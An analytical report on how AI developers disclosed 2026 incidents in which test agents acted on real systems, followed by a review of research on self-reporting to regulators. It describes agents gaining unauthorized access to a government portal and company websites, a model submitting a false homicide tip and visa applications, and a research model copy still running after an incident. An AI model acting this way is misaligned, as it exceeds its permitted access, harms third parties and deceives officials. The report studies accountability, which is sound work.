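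Albanese announced the breach after a phone call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), he told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government and that how it did so was also unacceptable. Albanese would have had no grounds for either complaint if OpenAI had called a senior official in August.

His deputy, Richard Marles, was more concerned about what the agent did. Marles described the data as "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since published it. He compared the agent to someone who had climbed a fence that was not particularly high. "It wasn't asked to," he said. "That's our concern here." He also saw the breach as a warning about technology developed without safeguards. Earlier notice from OpenAI would not have addressed these objections.

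Even on a mild view of the data, it is unclear how severe the incident was, because an agent that can create a file on a government server might have done something worse there. Marles said this was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to the Australian government's systems. For 12 days after the email, the government was unsure what the agent had done. Some of the anger was probably a response to the danger and novelty of the incident.

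The government's own security agencies had not noticed the breach in almost three months, and an official inquiry was going to examine why. Ministers therefore had an obvious interest in talking about OpenAI's delay instead. OpenAI later conceded Albanese's complaint, but the ministers' interest is a reason not to judge how much trust the company had lost by the strength of his language.

The government responded by closing the portal, moving the data to more secure systems, setting up a taskforce and ordering a rapid review by its agencies. Albanese said the inquiry would also consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. It is hard to attribute any of this to the late notice. Charges would probably concern the access rather than the email, and Information Age describes the breach as strengthening an existing case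 for a law.

OpenAI apologized on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorization and added, "We also should have handled our response better." Albanese's reaction was much milder than his comments five days earlier. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) paraphrases him as telling reporters that OpenAI had been very constructive and open with the government since the breach was revealed.

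A week later Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded to a parliamentary inquiry into AI in Sydney that the company had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026). He acknowledged that OpenAI should have alerted the government sooner and outlined changes that included immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. Altman did not attend (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

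Albanese's change of tone is the best evidence in this case that openness can soften an official, because the official and the incident stayed the same and only the company's conduct changed. But the plans for a law continued. Albanese may have had other motives. Australia hopes for AI data centers, and he had just extracted an apology from a large company, so he had little to lose by being gracious.

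### Anthropic's visa applications and homicide tip

On the day OpenAI apologized to Australia, Anthropic discovered that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI misbehavior, gives the fullest account in *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18 July the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was taking an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description, and submitted the form without a name or contact details. The tip went to a spam folder and never reached investigators, according to Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to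 spam folder* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, includes the tip among cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form "when it should not have". The company could have argued that this was not an incident, because its instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out forms.

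Another Anthropic model had applied for American visas. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official, who said that the model had submitted one application in May and 19 in August through the public form on the department's website. The official said that the department processed none of them and that the model had not hacked or compromised any of its systems. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the applications were incomplete and that Anthropic's agents submitted them after practice environments failed to load.

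The October report also covered more intrusive behavior, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to systems belonging to a university, a local government and a state agency. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year.

Most of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic knew about the tip, which it discovered 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them nine days later, on 7 October. Anthropic gives the date as 8 October and says it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. If the police are right, Anthropic contacted them slightly before it finished the review, which is to its credit. It told the State Department on 8 October, 38 to 68 days after the August applications and more than four months after the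 one in May, and contacted the White House on 9 October.

Anthropic did not name the organizations in its public report. It said it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and that the organizations had asked not to be named. It had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. Omitting the names gave the public a less complete report, but the agencies that had to check their systems had already heard from Anthropic.

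The report is also good evidence of initiative, because Anthropic probably ran little risk of being caught. Journalists would be unlikely to look first at a spam folder in Philadelphia or 20 unprocessed visa forms. But the company was under some pressure to be thorough. In July it had disclosed three cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests, and in September it had to disclose a fourth because its first review, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a batch, SecurityWeek reported. METR was investigating those cases, and another gap in Anthropic's account would have been embarrassing.

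### How the police and the White House responded

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic was unaware of the tip for 72 of the 81 days, so this was mainly a complaint about its monitoring. The police may not have cared whether the delay was in detection or reporting, because a false statement about a murder sat in their system for just as long either way. They also objected to the act itself, saying that the lack of any sign of a breach did not lessen the seriousness of an AI system posing as someone who knew about a homicide.

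The police announced the incident themselves on 9 October. They said that Anthropic planned to publish its own report that day, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that police officials had also met with the company.

In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had created on 4 October, condemned the "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organizations and the public, and to help anyone harmed. It then told all AI companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional", and that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

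The task force's word "fraudulent" suggests an intent to deceive, but Anthropic thought the model that sent the tip had only been producing example content. The demand for full openness with the public was also hard to reconcile with the wishes of the organizations that had asked Anthropic not to name them.

The statement acknowledged that Anthropic had made contact but gave it no credit. Instead, the task force treated the disclosure as proof that the government had been right to set up the task force. A company deciding whether to report its next minor incident could reasonably conclude that the government will use its report the same way.

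The task force's actions were milder than its words. Curi and colleagues note that it specified no penalties for companies that fail to report. Its demand also applied to every AI company, so Anthropic's competitors shared the burden. The task force repeated Anthropic's assurances that the activity had stopped and that nothing similar was going on, without saying it would check them. That looks like regulatory trust, although the task force issued its statement the day it heard of the incident and had no time to check anything.

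Two other circumstances make the response hard to interpret. The task force was five days old, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications prompted its first action. A new body looking for a first case might have responded strongly to almost any disclosure that week. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. In June the government had ordered it to block foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) describes the order as part of a growing showdown.

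Conrad Stosz, who once led the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now works at the AI oversight lab Transluce, gave Anthropic the clearest credit. He found it "encouraging" that the company had volunteered more incidents, but thought the disclosure also showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

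### Google and the three companies

Google's case involved actual intrusions but no known government victim. During a cybersecurity test in May 2026, its Gemini model got into websites belonging to three real companies. Google did not disclose this until The Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites a 19 September report by The Verge. Google said the model stopped each time.

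Between 111 and 141 days passed from the test to the publication of that report, depending on when in May the test took place. This can't be compared directly with the Australian case, where the 84 days were the time to notification. If Google called the three companies in May, they were better off than Services Australia was, whatever the public knew. If Google did not, its conduct was the worst of the three developers.

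Google showed no initiative, at least publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed intrusions during tests by the end of July, so Google had examples to follow, but it stayed silent for another seven weeks. Bot Mutiny's short summary of the case mentions no reaction from officials.

The table compares the four incidents. A dash marks an entry that the dates and accounts above do not settle.

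| Incident | Known harm | Event to notice | Discovery to notice | How the company gave notice | Who made it public | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Access to non-public data, "not particularly sensitive" | 84 days | At least 29 days | Email to a public tip-off inbox | The prime minister | Public rebuke, taskforce, inquiry into possible charges |
| Anthropic: visa applications | 20 false applications, none processed | 38 to 68 days for 19 of them; over four months for one | About one to two weeks | Direct contact with the department | US officials; Anthropic's report named no agency | Public rebuke and a reporting demand to all AI companies |
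| Anthropic: homicide tip | A false tip in a spam folder | 81 days | 9 days | Direct contact, then a meeting | Police and Anthropic on the same day | Police called the delay "unacceptable" |
| Google: three companies' websites | Access to three websites; the model stopped, according to Google | – | – | – | Google, after a newspaper asked | – |

### Did self-reporting earn a milder response?

The victims in these incidents differ too much for the table to show whether candor leads to more official anger. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered what they had found and received public rebukes, while Google waited for a newspaper and appears to have faced less official anger. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had interfered with government systems, and a government that is the victim has both a motive to complain and an audience. A private company whose website an AI model has entered may prefer that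 nobody hears about it.

Anthropic notified the police nine days after it discovered the tip, whereas OpenAI took at least 29 days to give notice after it had documented the breach. Anthropic also contacted the affected agencies directly. Australia later considered criminal charges, while the White House made demands without penalties. This fits the idea that faster and more direct notice leads to milder treatment.

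It also fits several other explanations. Filling in a public form is less serious than entering a closed part of a government server. Australia had little day-to-day authority over a foreign company, so a criminal inquiry and a new law were among the few tools it had. The White House was dealing with an American company in an industry that it wants to lead the world, and it had already secured a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, so it could get much of what it wanted by asking.

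Earlier scandals affected both cases. Albanese heard about the Medicare breach after a summer of news about OpenAI's agents, and only a week after OpenAI had announced a framework for disclosing such behavior. He might have been more patient with a company without that history. Anthropic's disclosures came two weeks after his rebuke, when officials had more reason to ask what else AI companies had not told them. If Anthropic had made the same report in April, it might have been thanked.

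Albanese and the Philadelphia police both called the notice they received unacceptable, after 84 and 81 days respectively, even though OpenAI had known about its incident at least three times as long as Anthropic had known about its own. The police explicitly counted the time Anthropic took to detect the tip as part of the delay. Two statements are not much evidence, but they suggest that officials measure delay from the event, as a victim would, and give a company little credit for reporting an incident quickly once it knows about it.

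That would give companies a good reason to improve their monitoring, since an incident they detect the same day can't lead to an 80-day delay. It would also give them a reason not to search old records, because anything they found would already be weeks or months old and they would have to explain why they were reporting it late. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back over billions of past runs.

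## What experiments and enforcement data show about coming forward

We can't tell from the incidents of 2026 how much a company gains by coming forward, because the companies that did so had different victims and histories from those that did not. Experimenters can avoid this problem by describing the same failure to everyone and changing only what the company says about it. Researchers with enforcement records can partly avoid it by comparing companies whose records looked alike before some of them reported a violation. Nobody seems to have done either with AI developers and the officials who oversee them, so the nearest evidence comes from job interviews, hospitals, factories and company accounts.

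### Revealing bad news first

Researchers who study crisis communication call it "stealing thunder" when an organization reveals its own bad news before anyone else does. In a typical experiment, all participants read about the same failure, but half learn of it from the company and half from an outsider. In 2005, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that participants rated an organization as more credible when it had broken the news itself.

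*Weathering the crisis*, a 2016 experiment by Lee, found that stealing thunder worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. It also worked better on people who already felt attached to the brand. It did not change how severe participants thought the crisis was, which suggests that coming forward improves people's opinion of the company without changing their opinion of the incident.

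Regulators are unlikely to meet the conditions Lee found. Officials read company statements as part of their job and will usually notice an attempt at persuasion, and few of them are fond of the company's brand. A frank blog post may therefore improve an AI developer's standing with its customers much more than with the agency that oversees it.

These experiments also tend to measure customers' reactions. *Should the shady steal thunder*, for example, describes an experiment with 273 Dutch participants that varied who broke the news, the organization's earlier reputation, and whether the crisis involved a harmful product or a moral failing. The experiment measured their trust in the organization and willingness to buy from it. A customer who loses trust can shop elsewhere, but a regulator still has to deal with the company and can demand its logs.

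Speaking first is only one part of candor. *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021) treats timing and transparency as separate factors. The study collected the views of 286 Korean participants, then ran an experiment that varied the timing of the disclosure, how transparent the company was and how well it followed up. It stresses transparency and follow-up, which is a reason not to expect much from an early announcement alone.

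There is very little evidence about AI companies in particular. There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 comparing how people judged the same AI incident after different kinds of disclosure, and no poll that measured an AI company's reputation for honesty before and after it disclosed an incident. General polls about trust in AI companies are a poor substitute because the answers also reflect views on jobs, safety and the technology itself.

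An experiment of this kind would be cheap. Researchers could describe the Medicare portal breach to 1,000 Australians, telling half that OpenAI had telephoned the government in August and the other half that it had emailed a public inbox in September. They could then ask both groups whether the government should inspect the company, prosecute it or leave it alone. A version with a few dozen serving officials would be harder to arrange but much more useful.

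### Apologies and denials

A company that has not come forward before it is accused must decide how to respond. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, studied this choice with 200 business students, who each played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which a recruiter tells the candidate that, according to her references, she once filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains.

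The film had four versions. In two, the references blame the candidate's poor knowledge of the tax code, and in the other two they say she did it on purpose. She then either accepts responsibility, apologizes and promises it won't happen again, or denies the accusation and blames office politics.

Whether an apology or a denial worked better depended on the accusation. When the references had accused her of incompetence, students rated her integrity at 5.3 out of 7 if she apologized and 4.3 if she denied it. When the references had accused her of dishonesty, the ratings were 2.7 for an apology and 4.4 for a denial. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that most people accept that a competent accountant can make a mistake but think only a dishonest one would cheat, so admitting to one deliberate act does lasting damage.

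This gives a company accused of hiding something a reason to say it was clumsy but didn't intend to mislead anyone. The law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and weak coordination for the company's incomplete briefings, and OpenAI told Australians that it had handled its response badly. Both explanations may well be true, but a company that had planned to mislead officials would have the same reason to offer them. A regulator should therefore not give them much weight without internal records to back them up.

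Regulators often learn later whether an accusation was true. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 444 students read a memo saying that the state accountancy board had investigated the candidate and found her either guilty or innocent. The table shows the average ratings, out of 7, from students told she was guilty.

| Accusation | Her earlier answer | Integrity | Willingness to hire her | Willingness to take a risk on her |
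|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Apology | 4.60 | 4.21 | 3.19 |
| Incompetence | Denial | 2.62 | 2.85 | 2.63 |
| Dishonesty | Apology | 2.63 | 4.07 | 2.90 |
| Dishonesty | Denial | 2.72 | 2.82 | 3.05 |

Falsely denying incompetence hurt the candidate on every measure. Falsely denying dishonesty lowered willingness to hire by 1.25 points, or about 0.8 of a standard deviation, but had almost no effect on perceived integrity. Kim and colleagues warn that penalties this small may not discourage such lies, and suggest that managers may have to reward honesty or punish lying more than they naturally would.

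The last column is the closest to regulatory trust, because its questions include whether the student would "keep an eye on" the candidate and would give her a critical task without being able to monitor her. Students who knew she had cheated and then lied about it were no less willing to take that risk than students she had confessed to. If officials reacted the same way, a company that had concealed an incident would gain little by admitting it.

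Officials would probably react differently from the students. The students saw the candidate once, on film, and had no earlier work of hers to worry about. A regulator that catches a developer in a lie also has to doubt that developer's other reports, and may have to explain to a legislature why it believed them. The students were also mostly in their twenties, and about a quarter of those in the second experiment got at least one question about the film or the memo wrong. No one in these experiments volunteered anything, so the experiments are more relevant to OpenAI's answers about the German wiki than to Anthropic's report on its visa applications.

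When the board cleared a candidate of dishonesty, students rated her integrity at 3.4 if she had already apologized for it and 5.3 if she had denied it. A developer that takes the blame before establishing that its own system was responsible could lose trust in a similar way. It can tell the affected party what it suspects and wait to apologize until it is sure.

*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, in which silence was a poor response to both kinds of accusation. Like an apology, silence does not dispel the suspicion of guilt, and like a denial, it offers no promise to improve. Cruise chose to say nothing when a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging.

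### Hospitals that told patients about errors

A hospital that tells a patient about a surgeon's mistake may be giving them grounds to sue. Even so, since 2001 the University of Michigan Health System has looked for its own errors, told patients about the ones it finds and offered compensation when it is at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, by Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, compared patients' claims from roughly six years before the change and six years after it.

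After the change, patients filed fewer new claims and lawsuits, and the hospital resolved claims faster and at lower total cost. Its spending on legal defense fell by 61%, according to Claims Journal's *Full Disclosure of Medical Errors Lowers Liability Costs, Study Finds* (2010). Kachalia thought the results supported the possibility that patients sue less when a hospital is prompt and open with them, but said several factors might explain the decline.

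A comparison of one hospital with its own past can't rule those factors out. The researchers concluded only that a hospital can run such a program "without increasing liability claims and costs", as quoted in HealthLeaders Media. Some evidence suggests that Michigan's improvement was not just part of a general trend. The Hospitalist reports that Michigan's costs and resolution times improved relative to those of 20 physician insurers, and that a veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, also had success with a similar program.

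A later evaluation covered 650,855 gastroenterology visits before and after a hospital program of this kind began. Medical Economics reports that 38 claims came from the earlier visits and 28 from the later ones, which made up nearly two thirds of the total. The rate fell from about 16 claims per 100,000 visits to about 7. The average time to resolve a claim fell from 1,000 days to 460, and the average liability per claim fell from $167,309 to $81,107. But with only 66 claims, a few expensive cases could change the averages a lot, and the most recent patients may have had less time to make a claim.

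These results are hard to apply to AI mainly because Michigan's patients were offered money as well as the truth. The totals don't show how many would have sued if the hospital had explained the error and offered nothing, so the results may not apply to an AI developer that notifies a victim without offering to pay for the damage.

The results also concern victims rather than regulators. They are a reasonable guide to how a company such as Hugging Face might respond to an early call from OpenAI, since it too must decide whether to cooperate or sue. A government that is the victim, as Australia's was, has other ways to respond.

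### Factories that reported their own violations

Environmental inspections provide the best evidence of how a regulator treats a company that has come forward. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, and nearly 3,500 facilities used this policy between 1997 and 2003. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined 688 of them over the following five years.

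They matched each of these facilities with others in the same industry that had reported nothing but had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. This gave them about 19,300 comparison facilities. They then measured how Clean Air Act inspections changed in each group and, at facilities that had to report accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and tank ruptures, how those releases changed.

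After a facility reported a violation, inspectors visited it 17% less often than expected from the comparison group. Its accidental releases fell by 20%, a drop of about 0.35 a year from an average of 1.7. The EPA had not promised fewer inspections to facilities that self-reported, so inspectors seem to have reduced their visits on their own judgment. Inspecting a company less often than others with the same record is what we would expect from a regulator that trusts it.

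Fewer inspections are still only an outward sign of trust. No one asked regulators, in this study or the others, how far they would rely on a company's next report. Inspectors may have stayed away because they considered the matter closed, or because they had more urgent sites to inspect. The few officials Toffel and Short spoke to disagreed. A former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to see disclosure as a "red flag". One inspector would be less suspicious of a company that came forward, and another would be more suspicious, because a company with one problem probably has others. The 17% average may therefore combine some inspectors who relaxed a great deal with others who did not relax at all.

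Facilities with no recent violations had 23% fewer inspections after reporting, and their accidental releases also fell by 23%. Toffel and Short found no sign of either improvement among facilities with a poor record, so inspectors appear to have judged well which facilities had become safer. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude more generally that companies that came forward improved their compliance and deserved the lighter treatment.

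Using hazardous waste enforcement data, Stafford (2007), in *Should you turn yourself in*, also found that inspectors visited facilities less often after the facilities reported a violation, but here the benefit was smaller for those with good compliance records. One possible reason for the difference is that inspectors already visited those facilities rarely and had few visits to cut. The studies also covered different laws, and Stafford followed enforcement for only two years.

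The disagreement matters for AI because frontier developers now have records, and by September 2026 OpenAI's was poor. If AI regulators behave like the inspectors in Toffel and Short's study, even a full and prompt report from OpenAI would have earned it little that month. If they behave like those in Stafford's study, a company with OpenAI's history had more to gain from such a report than one that officials already trusted.

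Both studies have a serious selection problem, because companies choose which violations to report. According to Stafford, earlier research on every case in the EPA's files from 1994 to 1999 found that over 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and recordkeeping. *Big field, small potatoes* likewise finds that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor and less likely to involve emissions than the ones regulators found. The EPA's policy also excluded violations that had caused serious harm.

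Matching facilities by their past records doesn't solve this. Two plants can have identical records even though one is about to report a missing form and the other a burst tank. So the results mainly show how inspectors treat a company that admits to bad paperwork. That may be a fair guide to how a regulator would treat a developer that reports a gap in its logs, but not one that reports that its agents broke into another company's systems.

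Most of the facilities that reported nothing in Toffel and Short's study may have had nothing to report. If so, the study mostly compared facilities that disclosed a violation with facilities that had none, rather than with facilities that concealed the same violation. Toffel and Short also note that facilities are more likely to come forward after a period of close scrutiny, which Kaplow and Shavell's model would predict if scrutiny makes companies expect to be caught. Some of the reports in these studies may therefore have been less voluntary than they appear.

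Even if the findings are right, most AI regulators have no such reward to offer. An environmental agency can visit an honest factory less often because it inspects factories routinely. If it trusts the wrong factory, a later inspection or a polluted river may reveal the mistake. The White House task force that rebuked Anthropic had no routine inspections to cut. It could have shown trust in smaller ways, such as asking Anthropic for fewer records than it asked of companies that had reported nothing.

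### More sanctions but smaller fines

Studies of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices company accounts, are less encouraging. Companies that find errors in their published accounts must issue a correction, called a restatement, and some do this much more openly than others. *Do More Transparent Corporate Actions Following a Restatement Influence the SEC's Decision* (Files, 2009) examined 1,249 restatements that companies announced in press releases between 1997 and 2005. The SEC sanctioned the company, its managers or both in 119 of these cases.

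After controlling for five measures of the misstatement's severity, Files found that a company that had commissioned an independent investigation of itself had 344% higher odds of a sanction. Putting the restatement in the headline of the press release, instead of lower down, raised the odds by 68%. For a company that otherwise had a 5% chance of a sanction, the investigation alone would raise it to about 19%, and the headline alone to about 8%.

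Yet the companies that had investigated themselves paid smaller penalties when the SEC sanctioned them. *SEC enforcement* (Files, 2012), the published version of this research, also reports that cooperation made a sanction more likely and the penalty lower.

Both can be true because the SEC makes two decisions. It first decides whether to bring a case. It can't pursue every restatement, so it has reason to prefer cases it can win with little effort, and a company's own investigation can supply the evidence. It then decides how large a penalty to seek, and can reward the company's help by seeking a smaller one.

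Candor may not explain all of the increase in sanctions. A company may call in outside investigators because its managers already suspect something worse than the published figures suggest, and the five measures of severity might not capture what they know. In that case, the 344% figure overstates the risk of cooperating. The SEC's smaller penalties would also be more lenient than they appear, because they were for worse cases.

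Whether a company benefits from cooperating depends on how much cooperating raises the chance of a sanction and how much it reduces the penalty. Suppose a sanction would normally cost the company $10 million and has a 5% chance of happening, so the expected cost is $500,000. If cooperating raises the chance to 19%, the penalty would have to fall by about 74% to keep the expected cost the same. *The Monetary Benefit of Cooperation in Regulatory Enforcement Actions for Financial Misrepresentation* finds that cooperation has monetary benefits, but it covers companies that regulators had already caught. A company that nobody has noticed has more to lose by coming forward.

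Speed was the part of candor that helped at both stages. In a summary of the research, Files (2011) reports that prompt disclosure of a restatement made a sanction less likely and reduced the penalties. Files measured promptness by counting the days from the end of the misconduct to the first public announcement, so a company that was slow to discover its error scored as badly as one that knew and kept quiet. The Philadelphia police measured Anthropic's delay in much the same way.

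The effect of headlines also changed over time. Before 2003, all three forms of openness that Files studied, including a more visible type of SEC filing, made a sanction more likely. Congress then doubled the SEC's budget and required it to review every public company's disclosures at least once every three years. From 2003 to 2005, a headline no longer had a significant effect, and the more visible filings made a sanction less likely. The SEC began to require those filings for restatements in 2004, so part of this change may come from the SEC punishing companies that broke the new rule. But the change also makes sense because an agency that reviews every company has less reason to pursue the ones in the news than an agency that learns of problems mainly from the news.

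AI regulators today look more like the SEC before 2003. They have few staff and learn of many incidents from company announcements and newspapers. Anthropic received a rebuke and Google apparently did not, which fits this pattern, though the two cases differ in other ways.

Leone, Li and Liu (2020), in *On the SEC's 2010 Enforcement Cooperation Program*, provide evidence that a regulator can change whether cooperation helps or hurts a company. They limited their sample to restatements that reduced a company's reported income, to focus on deliberate misconduct, and scored companies on four kinds of cooperation. From 2002 to 2010, each additional point raised the probability of enforcement by 4.2% and penalties by $2.04 million. In 2010 the SEC added detailed cooperation policies to its enforcement manual. From 2011 to 2014, each additional point reduced the probability of enforcement by 4.6%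 and penalties by $2.55 million.

The table compares their results for each kind of cooperation with those of Files. A dash means the researchers reported no clear effect or did not study that kind of cooperation.

| What the company did | Files | Leone and colleagues, 2002–2010 | Leone and colleagues, 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated itself | More sanctions, lower penalties for the company | Penalized | Penalized only if it did not share its findings with the SEC |
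| Disclosed prominently | More sanctions for headline disclosure | Penalized | – |
| Disclosed promptly | Fewer sanctions, lower penalties | – | Rewarded |
| Replaced executives | – | Penalized | Rewarded |

The studies disagree about penalties in the earlier period. Files found that companies paid less if they had investigated themselves, whereas Leone and colleagues found that more cooperative companies paid more. The focus on deliberate misconduct and the use of a combined score may each explain some of the difference, but the disagreement is still a reason to be cautious about either figure.

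The evidence for a change after 2010 also comes only from comparing two periods. Congress created large rewards for whistleblowers that same year, which gave companies another reason to report first and the SEC another source of evidence. Still, Leone and colleagues found other signs that the SEC had changed its approach. Its staff mentioned cooperation more than twice as often in speeches, and its enforcement releases began to describe what a cooperative company had done instead of using a stock phrase.

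Companies seem to have adjusted to the SEC's incentives. After 2010 they became more likely to replace executives, which the SEC now rewarded. They also carried out fewer independent investigations, which the SEC still penalized if companies didn't share the results. An AI regulator would not want developers to investigate less, because it depends on them to search their own records, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare breach.

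The SEC's experience suggests that a regulator's stated policy on handling reports affects whether companies benefit from being honest. The White House task force demanded prompt reports from AI companies but did not say how it would treat a company that sent one.

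## Why companies hold back, and what disclosure costs them

A regulator can miss an important fact about an incident even if nobody at the company decides to hide it. Several people have to notice the fact, understand it and pass it on, and most of them have other work to do. Some also have good reason to keep quiet, because a frank account of a failure can be expensive.

### From the engineer to the regulator

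Some facts are lost before anyone can report them. OpenAI's monitors did not alert staff to the Hugging Face intrusion until days after it ended. A company may also fail to realize that its own system was responsible, as apparently happened at OpenAI with the malicious activity on RubyGems.

Engineers who learn that their system did something wrong have to decide whether it matters. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert and advised that the test did not need to stop. If engineers do report the problem, managers may want to finish investigating before they disclose it. Anthropic says it told Philadelphia police about the false tip only after completing its technical review. Lawyers then review what the company sends out, and two of Cruise's lawyers had the chance to add the dragging to a crash report but did not. Press staff may also prefer to say as little as possible, as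 when Cruise left in place a public statement that its leaders knew was incomplete.

Small losses of information at each of these six points compound. If each point lets through 90% of what a regulator would want to know, the regulator receives 53% of it, and if each lets through 80%, the regulator receives only 26%. These figures are only an illustration, since serious facts are probably more likely to get through than minor ones. But a company can give a regulator a very incomplete account even when each employee has left out little. The lawyer who edits the report may have no idea what the engineers considered too minor to mention.

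In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) follow the warnings inside OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face intrusion. They count 64 days from 26 May, when a team first saw agents misbehaving, to 29 July, when the company found a last copy of a research model still running. On 27 June, agents scanning OpenAI's research network for open connections triggered an alert. Researchers traced it to a particular test, so the company knew whose agents were responsible. The warning had little effect because staff did not think it serious enough to stop the test.

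Nguyen and colleagues also object to companies describing such agents as "rogue". They argue that the word draws investigators' attention to the model's behavior and away from the managers who set its limits and chose to continue. An account of an incident can describe every action the agent took and still leave out material facts, such as who removed the safeguards. OpenAI's report did disclose that the company had deliberately loosened its rules for some tests, so this criticism applies better to how people talked about the incident than to the report.

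### What a frank report gives to plaintiffs and prosecutors

A report that helps engineers prevent future incidents can also help someone sue the company over the one it describes. In their October guidance, as Hoefer describes it, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. Plaintiffs in American negligence cases usually have to show that the company should have foreseen the harm, and prosecutors often have to prove what the company knew. A developer that follows the guidance will have created a dated record containing much of the evidence for both.

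Critics have already used OpenAI's August report. Nguyen and colleagues took much of their timeline from it, and they describe the on-call staff's advice of 27 June as "monitoring alert overridden". They list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and a group of states, along with separate ones in Alabama, California, Florida and Montana. Alabama's began two days before OpenAI published the report, so the report did not prompt all of these inquiries, but all of the investigators can now quote it.

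The cost of lawsuits can easily exceed any likely fine. Suppose a developer's agent damages another company's systems, and the victim doesn't know who did it. If the developer reports the incident, the victim will sue for $10 million and has a 60% chance of winning, so reporting costs $6 million on average. If the developer stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the victim finds out and brings the same lawsuit, so silence costs $1.8 million on average. If a fine for concealment applied only when the victim found out, it would have to exceed $14 million to make reporting cheaper. Cruise paid three authorities a total of about $2.1 million for poor disclosure.

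Most of the difference in this example comes from telling the victim at all, so a vague report would not avoid it. Once a lawsuit begins, the plaintiff can ask the court to order the company to produce its logs and internal messages, so an evasive report may only delay disclosure of the worst facts. The legal argument for holding back is therefore much stronger when nobody outside the company knows about the incident than when a victim or journalist has linked the company to it.

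Legal privilege makes the decision to disclose harder. American courts generally let a company keep communications with its lawyers confidential, so companies have a reason to let lawyers run the investigation. The privilege can protect the investigation report, though not the underlying facts. In most courts, a company that gives the report to a regulator can no longer withhold it from private plaintiffs. A developer may therefore withhold its findings even from a regulator it trusts, because sharing them could let others obtain them too.

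Lawyers also have legitimate reasons to slow a report down. The first account of an incident is often wrong, and a plaintiff may quote an engineer's early guess for years. Removing a guess makes the report more accurate, but removing a known fact because it looks bad makes it misleading, and a regulator who sees only the final version can't tell which happened.

### Searching harder and looking worse

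A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that does not. Suppose one developer has had 40 incidents and finds 75% of them, while another has had 200 and finds 10%. If both publish everything they find, the first reports 30 incidents and the second reports 20, so the first looks less safe even though it had a fifth as many incidents.

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behavior, according to Axios reporting summarized in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026). Much of the increase in known incidents probably came from looking for them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously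 discovered or disclosed.

Officials could allow for this by asking each company how much it searched. Anthropic reported that its first review covered roughly 141,000 test transcripts, so an outsider could calculate an incident rate. But the review missed a batch, and a company that searches many records badly would also have a low rate. A regulator would need to test the search itself, for example by hiding a few known incidents among the records and seeing how many the company finds.

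### What the FTC asked for

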